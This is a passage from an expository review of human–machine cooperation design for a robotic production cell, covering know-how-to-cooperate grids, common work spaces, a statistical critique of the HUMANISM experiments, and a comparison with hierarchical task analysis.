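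Skills, rules and knowledge describe how an actor controls its own activity, but not how it deals with other actors. A ground robot might drive perfectly, follow every delivery rule and still arrive with components that the other ground robot has just delivered. Pacaux-Lemoine, Berdal and their co-authors say in the abstract of their paper on the cell that Cognitive Work Analysis lacks a tool for clearly specifying how the supervisor and the manufacturing system cooperate. *A Graph-Based Conceptual Modeling Framework to Design for Human–Robot Coordination* (IJtsma and Hargis, 2025) reports that in changing, unstructured surroundings the need for cooperative competencies increases as robots become more advanced.

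### Know-how and know-how-to-cooperate

The team turned to research on human–machine cooperation, part of which began in air traffic control in the 1990s. The psychologist Jean-Michel Hoc and the automation specialist Patrick Millot supervised Marie-Pierre Pacaux-Lemoine's doctorate at Valenciennes. In 1998, Hoc and Pacaux-Lemoine published a study of how air traffic controllers cooperate with each other and with machines. Her profile page at Université Polytechnique Hauts-de-France lists later projects on fighter aircraft, cars, robots and remotely driven trains.

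In 1996, Hoc defined cooperation by two conditions. Each actor pursues goals and can interfere with the other's goals, resources or procedures. Each also tries to manage this interference to make the other's work, or a common task, easier. Hoc accepted that the two sides may not meet these conditions equally.

By this definition, the shuttles at Valenciennes cooperate slightly with each other, since a queue at one robot sends other shuttles elsewhere. They do not cooperate with the supervisor, because their rule takes no account of the supervisor's goals. The supervisor therefore has to manage all the interference between the supervisor and the shuttles.

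The model divides what a cooperating actor needs into two parts. Know-how is the ability to control the process itself, apart from any dealings with other actors. It depends on capacity as well as competence, since a well-trained supervisor with no attention to spare cannot use the training. It also requires access to information and controls. Know-how-to-cooperate is the ability to model other actors, draw on their know-how and manage conflicts with them. In 2024, Tula, Pacaux-Lemoine and colleagues, in *Applying a Systematic Approach to Design Human-Robot Cooperation in Dynamic Environments*, listed four abilities under each:

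| Know-how | Know-how-to-cooperate |
|---|---|
| Gather information about the process | Gather information about the other actors |
| Analyse the information | Detect interference between the actors |
| Decide what to do | Manage the interference |
| Carry out the decision | Allocate functions among the actors |

A model of another actor can be very simple. A production robot might need only the fact that a ground robot usually takes about a minute to deliver. People build such models by training and working together, but a machine's designer has to supply either the model or a way for the machine to learn it. The model also has to stay up to date. If a stack of boxes narrows the aisle and deliveries start taking two minutes, a production robot that still assumes one minute will request them too late.

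Actors can allocate a function by sharing it or by trading it. Pacaux-Lemoine and Flemisch explain in *Layers of shared and cooperative control, assistance, and automation* that in shared control a person and a machine both control the same situation, whereas in traded control they pass control between them. A supervisor and a ground robot share control if the supervisor steers while the robot's software can still stop it before a collision. They trade control if the robot drives until it meets an obstacle and the supervisor then takes over completely. Trading needs a handover that tells the person taking over where the robot is, what it was doing and what stopped it. With sharing, the designer has to decide whose command takes effect when the two disagree.

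Measuring know-how-to-cooperate is harder than defining it. *From Human-Human to Human-Machine Cooperation in Manufacturing 4.0* (Habib, Pacaux-Lemoine and colleagues, 2021) reports a follow-up study on the cell in which participants answered a questionnaire based on the model. It covered the shuttles' know-how, the participants' own ability to cooperate with the shuttles, and the shuttles' ability to cooperate with them. On average, participants rated the shuttles above the middle of the scale for detecting and managing conflicts with the supervisor, although the shuttles only react to fields and have no model of the supervisor. The answers are useful for learning what people believe about a machine, but to learn what it can do, designers would have to create a conflict and see whether it responds.

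### The common work space

A supervisor and a shuttle cannot talk or watch each other as people working side by side can. Pacaux-Lemoine and Serge Debernard therefore proposed a common work space, a shared display of the process and of each actor's know-how and intentions. They proposed it for air traffic control and later applied the idea to fighter aircraft. Millot and Pacaux-Lemoine (2013), in *A common Work Space for a mutual enrichment of Human-machine Cooperation*, present it as the medium through which people and machines cooperate, and propose extending it to support a team's shared awareness of the situation.

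An ordinary display might show that a production robot has four components left. A common work space would also show that one ground robot intends to deliver more in 65 seconds, and that the supervisor has reserved the other for a different job. The actors could then object to each other's plans before carrying them out. The supervisor would see this information on a screen, while the ground robots would read and write the same entries as data. Unlike the shared model of constraints in the Delft thesis, the common work space also includes what each actor can do and intends to do.

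The published cell had no complete common work space. The team kept the ground robots' interface separate from that of the shuttles and production robots, except for a shared planning screen, because of how the ground robots' controls had originally been built. The supervisor had to combine information from four screens.

Putting everything on one screen could overwhelm the supervisor with messages if the machine reports every intention. *Autonomy Degradation Workspace*, by Nylin, Lundberg and Johansson Westberg, considers when a machine should consult a person and how much detail it should give. In their imagined air traffic system, the controller makes the plans and the automation keeps aircraft apart. Two aircraft are about to pass within five nautical miles of each other, which is too close. The most efficient solution is to turn one slightly to the right, but this would bring it too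 near the next sector. A controller could ask a colleague in that sector for permission, but the automation has neither the authority nor the means to do so. A left turn would keep the aircraft clear of that sector but make the flight longer.

The automation therefore presents the choice to the controller while the right turn is still possible. Nylin and colleagues recommend adapting the timing to the controller's situation, which the automation monitors, but fixing the level of detail in advance so that people know what to expect. They scripted the aircraft's movements because no such automation existed, so the case illustrates the design but does not test it. It still adds a useful requirement to the model of cooperation, which is that a machine needs information about whether the supervisor has time to answer, as well as about what the supervisor is responsible for.

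### Working from opposite ends

Cognitive Work Analysis starts with the functions that the work requires and then specifies the actors' competencies. Research on human–machine cooperation starts with each actor's current or future competencies and combines them to find functions that the actors could share or trade. This research considers the actors first because a designer cannot plan a handover without knowing what each actor can do and what each knows about the other.

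The Valenciennes team acknowledges that the cooperation approach, which starts with the actors, usually covers only part of a process and particular kinds of workers, and that it offers only experiments for checking one view of the process against another. A designer who started with a shuttle and a supervisor could specify their exchanges in great detail without noticing that the cell was about to run out of components.

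#### The grids

The main tool of the cooperation approach is a grid for a pair of actors, which Tula and colleagues divide into four quarters. For a person and a robot, the designer starts at the top left with the know-how of both. The top right holds the person's know-how-to-cooperate with the robot, and the bottom left holds the robot's know-how-to-cooperate with the person. The bottom right describes how they share information, decisions and actions through the common work space.

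Tula and colleagues give the example of an operator and two robots searching for an object in a collapsed building. The operator studies the blueprints while the robots scan the rubble. When the robots meet debris, the team pauses while the operator decides whether they should clear it. If the structure becomes unstable, the operator has to decide quickly whether to continue, change direction or leave. Messages may arrive too late for the operator to make this decision, so Tula and colleagues suggest that a robot facing an unknown danger should make a preprogrammed safe pause. They also conclude that the team needs a software assistant to interpret sensor data and pass information between the operator and the robots.

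For the production cell, the Valenciennes team says that designers would have used six grids:

- Supervisor and shuttles
- Supervisor and production robots
- Supervisor and ground robots
- Shuttles and production robots
- Shuttles and ground robots
- Production robots and ground robots

With *n* kinds of actor, there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 such pairs, so treating the decision support system as a fifth kind would raise the number to ten. The six grids leave out cooperation between machines of the same kind. Tula and colleagues likewise treat their two robots together because robots generally have similar abilities. But that similarity means two ground robots can both set off to make the same delivery. Adding a grid for each of the three kinds of machine would bring the total for the cell to nine.

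#### The proposed bridges

The team regards the two approaches as complementary, and suggests that designers could use them in parallel or connect them at certain points:

- Work domain analysis would gain criteria for the quality of cooperation, functions for cooperating, and interfaces that support cooperation, such as a common work space.
- Strategies analysis would gain strategies for allocating tasks, along the lines that Rauffet and colleagues proposed in 2015.
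- Social organisation and cooperation analysis and worker competencies analysis would both use the grids. They would cover the supervisor's know-how-to-cooperate and both kinds of know-how for the machines.
- In the other direction, designers would compare the functions found by each approach to check that they were consistent and complete.

Adding cooperation to the first phase could make that phase less independent of the actors. The analyst can limit this effect by choosing criteria that apply however the work is divided. For example, "no duplicated deliveries" applies whether one program or five people send out the ground robots, whereas "good communication with the supervisor" applies only if there is a supervisor.

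The team suggests nothing specific for control task analysis. An obvious addition would be a question near the bottom of the decision ladder about whether another actor is already dealing with the problem. Without it, two actors could each go through the ladder correctly and still do the same job.

### An illustration: resupplying a production robot

In the experiment, the production robots had no link to the ground robots. The team later suggested that the production robots could send requests to the ground robots, and that the ground robots could make a common plan based on their own positions, their current tasks and each production robot's priority. The specification below develops this suggestion. It is an illustration with made-up times, not a published result.

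Production robot C has three components left and uses one every 40 seconds, so it will run out in 120 seconds. Robot B has four left and, with gaps between products, also uses one every 40 seconds. The first ground robot is at the store. It needs 30 seconds to load and 35 to drive to either production robot, so it can deliver in 65 seconds. The second ground robot is taking away a finished product and cannot deliver for 95 seconds. C sends a request and the first ground robot accepts it. Then robot A breaks down and its products go to B. B now uses a component every 20 seconds and will run out in 80 seconds.

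#### What each phase contributes

The work domain model links the supply of components to the purpose of finishing products on time, and lists the safety of people on the floor as a priority. The ground robot therefore has to sense obstacles, its own movement and whether it is carrying a load. The team's ground robots have an ultrasound sensor, a gyroscope, a contact sensor and a smartphone camera. None of these can measure the stock inside a production robot, so the ground robot has to receive that information by radio. A production robot has limited storage, so the ground robot should refuse to bring more than will fit.

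Control task analysis gives the goal of delivering components before the production robot runs out, without endangering anyone. It also helps define the alert. If *s* is the number of components left, *t* the time each one lasts, *L* the longest likely delivery time and *m* a safety margin, a production robot should send a request when *s* × *t* ≤ *L* + *m*. With *L* at 95 seconds and *m* at 25, C has to send a request when it has three components left. B did not have to send one at its slower pace, but the breakdown changed *t* and made its request urgent immediately. The request should therefore include the time at which the production robot will run out. The ground robot has to infer whether it can arrive by then and announce its expected arrival time.

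Strategies analysis shows how much information each ground robot needs about the other. If they serve requests in order of arrival, they need very little, but the first will go to C and the second will reach B after 95 seconds, leaving B idle for 15 seconds. If they plan together, they can swap jobs, so that the first reaches B after 65 seconds, the second reaches C after 95, and neither production robot stops. To swap, each ground robot needs the other's position and current job, and has to accept an exchange if it helps. Once the first has loaded components for C, it may have to refuse, because unloading them could take longer than the swap would save.

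The fourth phase concerns who may decide. Suppose the designers let the ground robots arrange swaps, while the supervisor sets priorities and can override the robots. If the supervisor orders the first ground robot to collect a finished product instead, the robot should announce that B will stand idle for at least 15 seconds, and then accept the order. The supervisor may know that a customer is waiting for that product, and a robot that kept to the best delivery plan would then obstruct the supervisor.

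It is harder to decide whether the ground robot should ever override the supervisor's commands. The team's abstraction hierarchy requires that the supervisor be able to take control of any machine at any time. But if somebody steps in front of a ground robot the supervisor is driving remotely, the robot's sensors may detect the person before the supervisor sees them on video. It would be safer to let the robot stop despite the command, which means sharing control of its movement. The designers would then need to provide a way to deliberately override the stop, because the sensors might misidentify a hanging cable as a person.

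Analysing the actors' competencies shows where the ground robot reaches its limit. Driving a clear route and choosing between requests both fit established routines. If a pallet blocks the aisle and no programmed detour works, the ground robot has to recognise this and ask for help. Suppose it stops 10 seconds after leaving the store for B, with 25 seconds of driving left. B will run out in 40 seconds, so there are 15 seconds to spare. The alert "obstacle detected" would leave the supervisor to work this out. An alert that B will stop unless the ground robot moves within 15 seconds would help the supervisor decide whether to interrupt other work. The supervisor also needs regular practice at remote driving, which a reliable ground robot will seldom provide.

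#### What the grids add

The phases supply most of the facts that the ground robot needs and the limits on its authority. The exchanges between actors need further specification, and the four parts of know-how-to-cooperate help to organise it. The table covers the ground robot's side of three pairs of actors.

| Ability | With a production robot | With the other ground robot | With the supervisor |
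|---|---|---|---|
| Gather information | Ask whether the rate of use has changed | Ask when its current job will end | Check whether the supervisor has reserved either ground robot |
| Detect interference | Notice that another delivery is already on its way | Notice that both have accepted the same request | Notice that a new order would delay a promised delivery |
| Manage interference | Refuse a duplicate request and name the ground robot that is coming | Leave the job to whichever can arrive first | Report the delay and suggest an alternative |
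| Allocate functions | Confirm the delivery, or release the request so that another actor can take it | Transfer the job only after the other confirms | Hand over driving with the position, obstacle and time left; take it back only when the supervisor releases it |

The middle column would not appear in any of the team's six grids, although the swap depends on it. The designers would have to add a grid for the two ground robots or find some other way to specify their exchanges.

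The designers must also plan for lost messages. If B receives no reply, it cannot tell whether the ground robot has refused or never received the request, so the ground robot should refuse explicitly. If no reply comes within a few seconds, B should repeat its request and then alert the supervisor. The transfer between ground robots also needs a confirmation, because otherwise each could leave the delivery to the other.

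Some conflicts involve more than two actors. Suppose the managers lower the energy limit and the supervisor weakens B's field to slow it down. B will then use fewer components, and its earlier request may no longer be urgent. A ground robot that still hurries to B could leave C short. The grid for the ground robots and the production robots omits energy, and the one for the supervisor and the production robots leaves out deliveries. The work domain model connects energy to deliveries because B's operations use both power and components. The designers could trace those links and require B to send a new run-out time whenever the supervisor changes its field.

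### What the team did and what followed

The bridges and the six grids remained proposals for the published cell. The team also did not build the link between production robots and ground robots, so nobody has tested a specification like the one above on the cell.

The idea of combining the two approaches predates the 2021 paper. A project summary from the French research agency ANR, *HUman-MAchines CooperatioN for flexIble production SysteMs*, describes a plan to use Cognitive Work Analysis to design assistance systems and the principles of human–machine cooperation to organise and share tasks. Berdal, Pacaux-Lemoine and colleagues (2019), in *Human-Machine Cooperation in Self-organized Production Systems*, proposed using Cognitive Work Analysis to merge technical research on self-organising production with research on human–machine systems. Guerin and colleagues (2019), in *Toward production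 operator 4.0*, took a cooperation perspective on warehouse order picking, using the same three phases as the Valenciennes team to identify planning and organising functions that a picker could share with new technology. These papers brought cooperation into Cognitive Work Analysis as a perspective but did not provide a step-by-step way to specify a machine's know-how-to-cooperate.

Later work has mostly developed the cooperation side. Pacaux-Lemoine, Habib and colleagues looked for "cooperative patterns", combinations of functions that suit particular situations, and applied them to the HUMANISM system. In *De la collaboration vers la coopération Humain-Robot*, Pacaux-Lemoine, Klement and colleagues (2023) considered cooperation between people and robots in dismantling used equipment, such as washing machines. Tula and colleagues used the grid without Cognitive Work Analysis, and said that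 it still needed a proof-of-concept experiment. A related project, *Cooperation*, implemented four levels of cooperation in a team of one person, two robots and a software assistant.

The closest candidate for a joint method is a doctoral thesis from the HUMANISM group, Berdal (2022), *Conception et pilotage d'un système de production Humain-cyber-physique*. Its title refers to what Cognitive Work Analysis contributes to a production system of people and machines. Pacaux-Lemoine's university profile page lists the doctorate under another title, which refers to the principles of human–machine cooperation. The two titles suggest that the work drew on both approaches, but do not establish that it combined them into one procedure. The profile page also lists a 2025 paper on modelling cooperation with grids, and still includes improving Cognitive Work Analysis among Pacaux-Lemoine's research themes.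 This later work offers no clear evidence of a tested method that takes a designer from the purposes of a system to a machine's know-how-to-cooperate, so designers who want to use both approaches have to connect them themselves.

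## What the experiments and applications show

Researchers have tested some parts of the combined approach, but not the whole. The evidence is strongest for the first phase, which models the work domain. There is much less evidence for the later phases, which deal with how people and machines divide the work.

### The HUMANISM experiment

The Valenciennes team recruited 23 engineering students aged 20 to 23 and reported keeping the data of 21. One group supervised the production cell with the decision support system, which in this experiment meant a fast look-ahead simulation and a planning aid that showed how much work was waiting for each operation and which robots could do it. The other group supervised the same cell without these tools. The groups did not differ significantly in age, gender or experience with production cells, remote-controlled vehicles and strategy games.

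Each student received a 30-minute presentation and practised for 15 minutes on different products, without disturbances. The student then ran the cell alone for 10 minutes. The team let the cell run for three more minutes so that nearly finished products could still count, with a penalty for lateness. To motivate the students, the team told them their scores would earn bonuses on a course grade.

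The plan called for 15 products, which needed 75 operations in all. After three minutes the energy limit began to fall, and 45 seconds later it had reached 65% of its original value. At minute five a production robot broke down. The team writes that the robot was idle for three minutes, but their timeline shows it working again after two. The limit rose to 80% a minute after the repair.

The capabilities of the seven robots, W1 to W7, made this combination difficult. Only W4 and W3, the robot that failed, can perform operation 5, which products of types L and I need. Only W4 can perform operation 3, which type T needs. During the breakdown, any product still waiting for either operation therefore had to go through W4. W4 also uses the least energy for operation 4, at 300 units compared with 450 and 475 for the alternatives. The students were supposed to respond to the lower limit by weakening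 the fields of the robots that used the most energy, which would have sent even more work to W4. The planning aid displayed the information a student needed to notice this, so the scenario was one in which the decision support system could be useful.

The system made no statistically significant difference to energy use or the number of finished products. However, the experiment could reliably have detected only a large effect. *From Human-Human to Human-Machine Cooperation in Manufacturing 4.0*, whose first sample appears to consist of the same students, reports an average of 6.8 finished products and a standard deviation of 1.58. With that much variation and about a dozen students per group, the experiment would have had an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of about two products, which is more than a quarter of the average.

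The average student also finished less than half the plan, and barely more than the six products that fill the shuttles at the start. The students' later loading choices therefore had little time to affect the number finished.

#### Which products the students loaded

The team did find a difference in the mix of products that students sent into the cell. It compared the first six products, one for each shuttle, and the next six. The team published percentages, and the table adds the numbers of students calculated from them.

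| Group | Two of each type, first batch | Two of each type, second batch | Most common mix, second batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without support | 54.55% (6 of 11) | 27.27% (3 of 11) | Two of each type: 27.27% (3 of 11) |
| With support | 16.67% (2 of 12) | 8.33% (1 of 12) | One L, two T, three I: 33.33% (4 of 12) |

These percentages fit groups of 11 and 12, or 23 students in total. The team recruited 23 but says it kept 21, so this analysis most likely included the two students whose data the team had excluded elsewhere. The follow-up paper keeps only 20 of the 23. Because the groups are so small, removing two students could change the results considerably. If both excluded students were among the six who loaded two of each type without support, the unsupported group's share would fall from 55% to 44%.

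The team concluded that the decision support system seems to diversify people's strategies. The first batch weakly supports this. Fisher's exact test, which suits small samples, gives a p-value of about 0.09 for 6 of 11 against 2 of 12, above the usual threshold of 0.05.

The second batch does not support the conclusion, because the choices of students with the system were no more varied overall than those of students without it. Fewer students with the system loaded two of each type, but their favourite was a different mix, chosen by a third of them. No mix was as popular in the group without support.

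More variety would not necessarily be an improvement. The team skipped strategies analysis, the third phase of the method, and attributes the variety to the resulting lack of precise strategies. If it had done that analysis and built a system that helped students find good plans, the students' choices might have become more alike.

#### What the students asked for

The students' written comments were more informative than the production figures. They said they had concentrated on immediate problems and found it hard to benefit from the planning tools. In their view, the shuttles were poor at detecting which robots could perform the next operation, so the students had to direct the shuttles themselves. They also had to divide their attention between four screens. They thought a lack of training might have contributed to their difficulties, and would have liked more time to plan before starting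 production.

The students asked for more cooperation among the machines. Production robots could alert the ground robots when their stocks were low, and W1, which unloads finished products, could alert them when products were waiting for collection. The shuttles and production robots could also work together more closely. The students also wanted to see where each shuttle was going and when it would arrive, and to get more advice and alerts for planning. The team concluded that the decision support system should propose solutions as well as show indicators.

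These comments mainly concern the fourth phase because they are about who should route products and dispatch deliveries. They are good evidence that the division of work overloaded beginners, but weaker evidence that it would overload experienced supervisors, who might direct a shuttle with little thought and have attention left for planning. The team did not repeat the experiment with the changes in place, so it is unknown whether the changes would have helped.

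#### Why the experiment cannot rank the method

Both groups used a cell and an interface that the team had designed using Cognitive Work Analysis. The experiment compared that design with and without one of its parts. A large benefit would have shown that the part was useful, but the lack of one does not show that the method failed. The team gives three possible causes of its mixed results: it used the method incompletely, the method has gaps, or the interface or the experiment had faults. The data cannot separate these causes, especially because the designers invented much of the interface themselves.

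The decision support system drew on control task analysis, the second phase, so the comparison bears most directly on that phase. However, the team gave each group its own written procedures, so the groups differed in their instructions as well as their tools.

The procedures also limit what the experiment can show about unforeseen events, which are the main reason for using the method. The only problems that occurred were machine breakdowns and excessive energy use. The students did not know when these would happen, but the procedures covered both. A better test would include a problem outside the procedures, such as a robot that reported the wrong stock level.

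To rank the method, researchers would have to give the same cell and budget to designers using a rival method, then compare how supervisors performed with each design. They would need several design teams for each method, because one talented designer could otherwise account for the result. UPHF lists "validation" of Cognitive Work Analysis among the project's aims, along with validation of an approach based on situation awareness and a common work space. The funder's summary, ANR's *DS03*, more modestly credits the project with enriching thinking about how people interact with such systems, which is a fairer description of what the experiment achieved.

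### Assistance designed from know-how-to-cooperate

Members of the Valenciennes group had already tested assistance designed from the cooperation model. In *Human-machine cooperation to design Intelligent Manufacturing Systems*, Pacaux-Lemoine, Trentesaux and Rey (2016) considered one operator working with one self-organising manufacturing system. They used know-how and know-how-to-cooperate to decide how to allocate tasks and how the operator and system would communicate and understand each other. Their first results indicated that the assistance improved overall performance and was acceptable to users.

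Pacaux-Lemoine, Trentesaux and colleagues (2017) developed this work further in *Designing intelligent manufacturing systems through Human-Machine Cooperation principles*. They used different levels of automation to vary how closely the operator was involved, so that a person could still step in when a machine broke down or the system deadlocked. They too reported advantages for their approach.

These results are more favourable than those of the HUMANISM experiment, but they do not show that the cooperation model is the better design method. A comparison with unassisted work can show that people benefit from assistance, but to credit the model, researchers would also need to test assistance designed without it. The studies do support the more limited claim that designers can turn the two kinds of know-how into a working system that people find acceptable. That contribution would belong to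 the fourth and fifth phases of Cognitive Work Analysis.

### One supervisor or a team

Another remedy for overloading one person is to add people. *From Human-Human to Human-Machine Cooperation in Manufacturing 4.0* compares the students who had run the whole cell alone with 24 others who worked in teams. One team member managed production, another managed the ground robots, and a third observed and wrote an evaluation. The experiment therefore compared two ways of organising people, not work with and without assistance.

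The researchers measured workload with the NASA-TLX, a standard questionnaire that combines six ratings, including mental demand, time pressure and frustration. Each weighted rating can reach 500, and the overall score can reach 100.

| Average | Working alone | Working in a team | Published p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished products | 6.80 | 7.04 | 0.273 |
| Energy used above the limit (kWh) | 623.60 | 418.08 | 0.106 |
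| Overall workload | 65.90 | 64.13 | 0.344 |
| Time pressure | 246.50 | 190.00 | 0.070 |
| Physical demand | 8.50 | 43.75 | 0.034 |
| Feeling of control over the shuttles (1–7) | 4.05 | 4.83 | 0.049 |

On average, teams exceeded the energy limit by a third less, but results varied so much between participants that this could easily be chance. The paper's summary reports lower physical demand in teams, but the averages show higher demand. Both averages are very low on a scale that goes up to 500, so the difference probably matters little in practice.

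The researchers interpret the stronger feeling of control as an improvement in the participants' know-how-to-cooperate. The evidence for this is thin. Feeling of control was the only significant result among eleven questions about cooperation, and eleven independent tests would produce at least one false positive about 43% of the time. The published p-values also appear to come from one-sided tests, which check only whether teams did better. A two-sided t-test on the same averages gives a p-value of about 0.10. Even if the effect is real, a student who has only the shuttles to manage may feel more in control without having become better at cooperating with them.

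The production figures have another problem. Members of a team share one production run, so 24 people in teams of three would normally produce eight independent results, but the researchers list 24. Unless each team did several runs, the p-values understate the uncertainty.

The researchers also sorted all the participants into two clusters by their scores and their use of the simulation. Participants in the higher-scoring cluster ran the simulation about three times on average, and those in the other cluster about once. This does not establish that simulating raised the scores, because some participants had no access to the simulation and the difference in use was not statistically significant. The high scorers also reported a much heavier workload (71.3 compared with 47.9), which a designer would miss by judging the cell on its output alone.

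The comparison is relevant to the fourth phase because it tests two divisions of work. It gives little reason to prefer either one based on output, and a factory would also have to consider the additional people's wages.

### Displays built from the work domain model

Researchers have tested the first phase much more thoroughly through ecological interface design, where the designer uses the abstraction hierarchy to decide what a display should contain, and the distinction between skill-, rule- and knowledge-based control to decide how it should look. Naikar explains its three principles: people should be able to act directly on objects on the screen, each constraint should have its own visible form, and the display should preserve the relationships in the work domain model so that people can reason about unfamiliar problems.

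A supervisor of the production cell might, for example, drag a shuttle to a different robot. The energy limit could appear as a line above a bar showing current consumption, so the supervisor could see at a glance how much energy was left. Selecting a robot with low stock could highlight the orders that would be late if it ran out.

In 2002, Vicente reviewed the research by asking whether designers could apply the approach to a real kind of system, whether it revealed information that existing displays lacked, and whether people performed better as a result. Naikar's later review lists ten groups of studies with positive findings on all three questions. Five concern process control, and the others concern information retrieval, medicine, network management, aviation, and military command and control. The process control studies began with a small simulated plant and progressed to industrial-scale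 petrochemical and nuclear problems.

Three findings support the method in particular:

- **Unfamiliar problems.** People generally did better with ecological displays on complex or non-routine tasks, and no worse on simple or routine ones. This is the pattern to expect from a method meant to help people adapt.
- **Content.** Some researchers presented both the ecological and the existing display as plain letters and numbers. People still did better with the ecological one, so better graphics cannot explain the whole benefit.
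- **Levels and links.** Performance improved as researchers added information from higher levels of the abstraction hierarchy. It also improved when they grouped information by its means-ends links.

The second and third findings are the most valuable because they isolate what the work domain model contributes. A similar experiment at Valenciennes could give every supervisor the same screens and controls but different information. One group would see only the state of each robot, a second would also see the functions that depended on it, and a third would see the effects on deadlines and energy use as well. If each group handled unusual events better than the one before, the team would have good evidence that the hierarchy was useful for this cell.

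Naikar selected representative studies and did not attempt a complete review, so the ten successes do not show how often the approach fails. Outside process control, each field had only one or two experiments. The displays also depend on sensors, and performance may suffer if a sensor is missing, noisy or broken. A real cell may not be able to report every stock level perfectly, as an emulated one can.

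The experiments also tested displays for people. Their results support the first phase and the part of the fifth that concerns the form of displays. They do not show that a machine with the same model would cooperate better, or that the fourth phase leads to good divisions of work.

Analysts have applied the method to many other problems, including training requirements, software specifications, the management of human error and the allocation of roles to automation. Naikar reported in 2011 that this work had influenced industrial projects but lacked empirical evaluation. Work on team design, including the design of a crew for an airborne early-warning aircraft, had also influenced projects without being evaluated empirically. Naikar suggested that proper tests might have to be done in a research setting rather than in industry. An organisation that needs one aircraft crew has little reason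 to pay for designing and training a second crew by another method to compare them.

### Planning military transport

The Valenciennes students wanted a machine that gave advice, and research on military transport planning is more relevant to that. *Designing collaborative automated planners for dynamically changing environments* (Truxler, Roth and colleagues, 2012) describes an automated scheduler whose users can revise priorities as circumstances change. Its displays compare available resources with the total demand on them at any given time. The scheduler uses mixed-initiative techniques, in which a person and a program both contribute to the plan and either can take the next step.

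Roth, Depass and colleagues (2017) explain in *Designing Collaborative Planning Systems* that a second tool's simulation needed a detailed description of the transport problem, which planners seldom had when the problem first came up. The designers therefore added software that converts a rough description into a detailed one. Planners who know only the total weight of the cargo, for instance, can enter that and start from there.

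In the scheduling study mentioned earlier (Roth and others, 2018), people could revise a machine's outdated options. *Designing human-AI systems for complex settings* cites it among the research showing that people and automation need to collaborate where change and surprise are common. The study supports the aims of the third and fourth phases by showing why a system should allow several strategies and let people contribute to the machine's part of the work. But its designers worked from the principles of joint cognitive systems, a related approach that treats people and machines as a single unit, so their success is not direct evidence for Cognitive Work Analysis.

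The transport case suggests why the students at Valenciennes got so little from their simulation. To try out an idea, a student had to express it as new field strengths for the production robots. For example, a student who wanted to keep W4 free for T products during the breakdown would have had to guess which fields to change, and by how much, while the cell was still running. Software like that of Roth and colleagues could translate the request into field strengths, simulate several versions and show the best.

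## Comparison with hierarchical and cognitive task analysis

A designer of such software would probably start with hierarchical task analysis rather than Cognitive Work Analysis. In *Hierarchical task analysis vs. cognitive work analysis*, Salmon, Jenkins and colleagues (2010) call hierarchical task analysis the most popular method in human factors, the field concerned with fitting work and equipment to people. The analyst breaks a goal into smaller goals and states the order in which to pursue them. Cognitive task analysis is a looser set of techniques for finding out what experienced people notice and how they decide. Both can supply much of what a programmer needs, so Cognitive Work Analysis, which maps the constraints first, has to add something to be worth the effort.

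### Goals, operations and plans

Hierarchical task analysis dates from the 1960s, when John Annett, Keith Duncan and others wanted to train process operators in the steel and petrochemical industries. *Hierarchical Task Analysis* (Annett, 2003) explains that the older time-and-motion studies did not suit jobs that were mostly monitoring and deciding.

In hierarchical task analysis, the analyst starts with a goal, stated as a checkable condition. The unit of analysis is the operation, which has a goal, an input that activates it, an action, and feedback that shows when the goal is met. For someone hammering a nail, the input is a nail that sticks out, the action is hitting it, and the feedback is a nail flush with the wood.

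The analyst then divides each operation into smaller ones, which must not overlap and must together cover the whole. A plan states when to do each one. Some plans are fixed sequences, some depend on a condition, and some require two operations at once. Annett gives Andrew Shepherd's analysis of a supermarket checkout as an example. "Clean conveyor" is one of five operations at the top, and the plan includes it only after a spillage. "Enter price" is three levels down and has five operations of its own, such as scanning the bar code or typing in the price. The choice among these depends on whether the goods are loose and whether the bar code is missing or unreadable.

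This division could continue indefinitely, so the analyst needs a rule for stopping. Annett and Duncan proposed multiplying the probability *p* that an operation will fail by the cost *c* of the failure, and stopping when the product is acceptably low. Suppose a cashier mistypes a price once in 50 times at a cost of $2, and accepts a forged note once in 1,000 times at a cost of $100. The expected costs are 4 cents and 10 cents, so the rarer mistake deserves more attention.

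The method also draws on a statistical argument by Alphonse Chapanis. If the errors of a system's parts are uncorrelated, their variances add up:

σ² = σ₁² + σ₂² + …

Suppose loading contributes a standard deviation of 10 seconds to a ground robot's delivery time, and driving contributes 5. The total standard deviation is √(100 + 25), or about 11.2 seconds. Eliminating the variation in driving would reduce it only to 10, while halving the variation in loading would reduce it to about 7.1. It therefore helps to divide the task until the largest source of error is visible, and to fix that source first.

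Errors are often correlated when actors depend on each other. Two ground robots that receive the same wrong stock reading will both go to the wrong place. An analyst who examined each robot's task separately would underestimate how often both deliveries fail.

### What experts notice

*Understanding Cognitive Work* (Sanderson, 2017) uses "cognitive task analysis" for approaches to analysing cognitive work other than Cognitive Work Analysis, though the two share much of their history. Klein's interviews with fire commanders are a well-known example of cognitive task analysis.

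Sanderson describes a procedure that Hollnagel, Pedersen and Rasmussen published in 1981 for studying nuclear plant operators. The analyst collects reports, interviews and recordings and arranges them into a coherent account of what each person did. The analyst then describes the actions in more general terms, compares several cases, and finally describes the operators' competence without reference to any particular plant.

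In Yan Xiao's study, anaesthesiologists filled syringes before an operation and laid them out systematically. In more general terms, they were giving themselves reminders and moving work to a quieter time. More generally still, experienced practitioners anticipate what may happen and rearrange their surroundings to make responding simpler. A supervisor at Valenciennes might similarly park a ground robot near a production robot that was likely to run short. If the designer had programmed idle robots to return to the store, the software would keep undoing this preparation.

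Experts cannot always explain what they rely on. Annett recalls a case in which skilled operators were unsure which cues they used for an important decision. Researchers blocked different sources of information in turn and found that the operators were unconsciously listening to the machinery instead of looking at the product. Replacing the machinery with a quieter model would have removed the cue without anyone realising it mattered.

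*Cognitive Systems Engineering* criticizes cognitive task analysis for having tended to concentrate on mental activities and neglect the environment in which people act. But the two approaches can complement each other. Rauffet lists interviews about critical decisions and recordings of people thinking aloud as data sources for Cognitive Work Analysis. An analyst can use what experts say to fill in a decision ladder, then use the work domain model to look for possibilities the experts have not mentioned.

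### The breakdown as a task analysis

The following table is a short hierarchical task analysis of the robot breakdown described earlier, in which three products need a new robot and the cell has little power to spare. Operation 3 covers only the case in which robot D pauses so that robot B can take the products.

| Operation | Plan | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| 0. Finish the three products within 100 seconds, using at most 65 units of power | Do 1, then 2, then 3 and 4 together | The third product is finished on time |
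| 1. Check deadlines, repair time and spare power | Any order | All the readings are current |
| 2. Choose a response | If B fits within the spare power, use B. If not, but C can finish in time, use C. If neither works but D can wait, pause D and use B. Otherwise, ask the managers which target to miss | One response is selected |
| 3. Reroute the products | Do 3.1, then 3.2, then 3.3. If D is still working 40 seconds after the breakdown, ask the managers | B has received all three products |
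| 3.1 Make D less attractive | – | No more shuttles head for D |
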